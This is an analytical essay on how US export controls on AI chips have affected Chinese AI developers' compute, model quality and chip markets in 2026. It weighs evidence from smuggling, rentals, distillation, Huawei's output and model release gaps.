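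Chinese state media describe a supercomputer in Zhengzhou, the Sugon 8000, as the first 100,000-chip cluster built entirely from Chinese technology. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, writes that the cluster could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for running AI models if used only for that. Li also suggests that electricity may decide the competition with the United States, because China has more of it to spare.

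So far, China has not lacked electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has about 43% as much capacity, but only about 14% as much AI compute by the customs estimate. Many of those data centers do ordinary computing rather than AI work, and American ones may have a larger share of AI chips for other reasons. But with that much data-center capacity, China would probably install more AI chips if it could get them.

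### What Chinese developers have said and done

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips, according to TIME. His claim is more credible because it admitted a weakness to customers and potential recruits, although a company that wants more chips might exaggerate how much the bans hurt it. DeepSeek's later experience also supports the claim. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

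Chinese chips may now be good enough to train large models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a large Chinese company can now train a big model without Nvidia, although it may need more chips and more engineers' time. In an earlier analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and badly documented, and expected developers to keep choosing Western chips when they could.

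Liang's remark about money does not apply to every Chinese AI company. Kyle Chan, who researches Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, had less compute than American ones. His *Written Testimony* attributes this to the export controls, the weakness and scarcity of Chinese chips, and much less access to capital. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI.

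The controls left small companies with fewer ways to get compute, but they were a bigger obstacle for large companies that needed the biggest clusters. ByteDance and Tencent could get licensed H200s, set up subsidiaries in Singapore and pay for leases years ahead. A start-up usually could do none of these things, and it may not be able to raise enough money to pay a smuggler five times the American price. A start-up that needs only 200 chips can probably still find them, but a company that wants to train the world's best model needs far more, and even ByteDance, with its money and lawyers, could not get a cluster like Colossus 2.

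### The gap between the best models

Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones despite having much less compute. In late November 2026, technology newsletter writer Michael Parekh put the American lead at three to six months and thought it could stretch to nine (*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. These judgments are based mainly on when companies release models of similar ability, so they depend on which tests and models the writer compares.

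It is tempting to conclude from a gap of a few months that the controls failed. But a large difference in compute can produce a small delay, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that everybody can use these improvements and that nobody's hardware changes. A developer with less compute then reaches the leader's level after:

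Delay in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

A developer whose hardware is also growing would catch up sooner. The calculation is crude, but it implies that if unrestricted sales doubled the compute of a Chinese company that had a tenth as much as its American rival, the company's delay would fall by two to eight months. The controls could therefore be having a substantial effect even if the gap is three to six months.

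The assumption that everybody can use the improvements is fairly realistic. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that companies learn one another's methods by reading papers, studying released models and hiring away researchers, which keeps the leading companies in both countries within about a year of each other. It adds that developing new methods depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

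Chinese companies have also used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves much of the experimenting that the first developer had to pay for, but it works only while another developer is ahead. Smuggled and rented chips also narrow the gap. Their use is evidence that enforcement was weak or the rules allowed too much, not that Chinese companies could do without American chips.

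Comparing the best models also doesn't show how many people can use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's main advantage, even if China's models are equally good, is having enough compute to run many more AI "workers". Two countries with identical models could get very different results if one could run ten times as many copies. RAND also expects the controls to matter more as training clusters grow. It estimates that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s, along with more electricity and more complicated engineering.

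A large gap would not prove that the controls worked, either. In November 2026, American AI companies were making distillation harder while the US government restricted rentals and prosecutors pursued smugglers. If Chinese models are nine months behind in mid-2027, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed. Beijing's limits on the H200 and Chinese companies' lower revenue would also be partly responsible.

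Prices and quantities of chips are better evidence because the controls affect them more directly. Chinese buyers were paying around five times the American price for B300 servers in late 2026, which they would not do if they could get similar compute elsewhere. By then, the controls were clearly limiting how much compute some companies had. A year earlier, when the markup was about 17%, the evidence was much weaker.

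### What free sales would have changed

Judging the controls requires estimating what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Two figures give a rough indication of that demand for 2026. Companies asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered RTX Pro graphics cards with a total list price of over $35 billion, enough to buy about 1.3 million H200s at $27,000 each.

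If most of the chips in the applications were about as fast as an H200, unrestricted sales would have added between 1.3 million and 3.4 million H100e to the 3 to 3.5 million already in China. That would have raised China's share of the world's compute from 7% or 8% to between 10% and 15%. The upper figures are probably too high, since several sellers may have applied to supply the same customer, and some legal purchases would have replaced smuggled chips. The Chinese government would also have had to allow the imports. Still, the added compute would have been large compared with what Huawei can make, though only a small fraction of what the United States has.

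The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses a similar scenario to argue for keeping the controls. It estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. The paper also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That seems much too pessimistic about Huawei, because a hundredfold increase on its 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, nearly four times what Nvidia shipped that year. The overstatement doesn't damage the main argument, because nobody expects Huawei to grow that fast.

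Supporters of stricter enforcement can point out that smuggling and rentals together gave Chinese companies well over a million H100e. If the November rule on data centers and the recent prosecutions stop most of the smuggling and rentals, the controls will have a larger effect in 2027 than in any earlier year.

Jensen Huang's argument that the controls help Huawei has some support, because Huawei is gaining customers. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the market for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese chips will take 90% of the domestic market.

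A company can gain a large share of a market that is short of chips without making many more chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that Huawei can't meet demand because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its production, so American sales would take little business from it. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever the US does. Both points fit the events of 2026, when Huawei's output depended on its memory supply and Beijing turned away H200s that Chinese companies wanted.

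Huang's argument is stronger for software. Epoch AI thinks that feedback from Chinese developers who have to use Ascends could help Huawei's software catch up, and unrestricted chip sales would have slowed this. If Huawei also gets enough memory in the 2030s, the controls may have helped create a serious competitor. That would be a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against several years in which China had less compute.

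Another objection is that the controls reduce American companies' sales and achieve little. They do reduce sales, as Nvidia's losses on the H20 showed. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers most of what it doesn't send to China, so it loses less than its former Chinese revenue. That loss could grow if supply catches up with demand. After the November rule, sellers were trying to find buyers for thousands of B300s in Asia, which suggests that chips from cancelled Chinese orders can't always be resold quickly.

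The claim that the controls achieve little is more convincing for models than for compute. Chinese models were only months behind in 2026, and a Chinese company can release a very good model without owning a million chips. For compute, the claim was fairly accurate in late 2025, when smuggled B300s cost little more than legal ones and large leases abroad were still allowed. It is much less accurate for the end of 2026, at least for a company that wants tens of thousands of Blackwells.
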